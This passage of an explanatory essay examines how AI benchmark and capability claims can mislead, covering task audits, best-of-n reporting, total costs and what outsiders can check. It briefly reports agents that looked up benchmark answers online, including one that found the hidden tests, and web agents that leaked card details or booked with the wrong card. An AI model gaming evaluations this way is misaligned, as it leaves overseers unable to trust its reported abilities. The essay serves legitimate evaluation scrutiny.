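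Later audits found faults in many of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken, while Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480, or 66%. In 223 tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, so the 66% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the scores were wrong. But 403 of the 480 had faults that can make correct solutions fail, compared with 56 where the instructions gave away too much or the tests were too weak. The old version therefore probably made good agents look worse more often than it made bad ones look better, at least when agents couldn't look up the fixes.

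Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When one rewrote a task's instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Without web access, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%. The models may have produced some solutions from memory, and the repairs may slightly favour Opus 5, because the researchers used its failures to help find faulty tasks. Kimi K3, whose failures they didn't use, still scored 97.5%.

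The repaired test can hardly separate the best models any more, because Opus 5 failed only about four tasks. Dan and colleagues also offer a harder set of 51 tasks, but each task is worth about two percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

### Attempts, costs and failures

Even a sound test can mislead if people report only their best run. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

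| Success rate per run | At least one success in 10 runs | In 50 runs | Average number of runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 100 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 20 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 5 |

Readers can tell these rows apart only by the number of attempts, which has to include rehearsals and abandoned runs. A developer should also say whether it fixed that number in advance or stopped at the first success.

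The total cost of all the runs matters for the same reason, as with the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw. If 5% of runs succeed, the average cost of a success is 20 times the cost of the successful run alone.

Reporting only the best of several runs can also inflate a benchmark score. Liu and Han cite a study that ran the same model and harness ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 points. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of ten runs can be expected to score about 2.3 points above the average. That is nearly as large as the 2.4-point gain over Claude Code that one company advertises for its own harness. Readers can't tell whether that gain is real without knowing how many runs the company made.

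Two products with the same success rate can carry very different risks, so test results should describe failures as well as count them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent that leaks a customer's credit card details scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer. Some agents in their tests booked flights with the wrong card.

### What outsiders can check

Developers can give outsiders several kinds of evidence, and each leaves something open.

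| Evidence | What outsiders can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | What the agent did, including shortcuts and failed attempts | Whether the developer left out other runs |
| A game recorded on a public server | The moves and the result | How much people helped outside the game |
| Hashes published in advance | That a report existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | Whether the finding is real, until the report comes out |
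| Outside evaluators with access | How the model does in tests the developer didn't run | What the evaluators couldn't see or publish |

Complete logs are especially useful for checking benchmark results. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all 21,730 of their runs, and by reading such logs they had already found eight cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online. But published logs and solutions can make later tests less reliable by giving away answers. One agent in Cursor's audit found an online copy of SWE-bench that included the hidden tests. Keeping some tasks private, as Scale AI did with SWE-bench Pro, is a reasonable precaution if someone other than the developer can inspect them.

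Secrecy is easier to justify for vulnerabilities, since full details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Publishing a hash of each report is a good compromise. If a developer publishes 100 hashes and later releases only the 30 reports that turned out well, readers can see that 70 are missing. But the hashes don't reveal findings that the developer never hashed, or how many runs it took to produce the findings.

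Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for public release. Most researchers therefore couldn't repeat the search. The essay on Schneier on Security criticised "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" and the lack of a false-alarm rate.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but usually on the developer's terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's unedited reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't make public. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR thinks it reasonable for a company to check for trade secrets, and says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, METR warns the public not to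 treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic show that such limits can affect what the public sees.

The reasons for secrecy don't cover everything developers leave out. An attacker gains almost nothing, and a competitor little, from knowing how many runs a search took, what they cost in total or how many findings were false alarms. Anthropic's later dashboard of candidate flaws, confirmed flaws and fixes shows that a company can publish many such counts while keeping the flaws themselves confidential.
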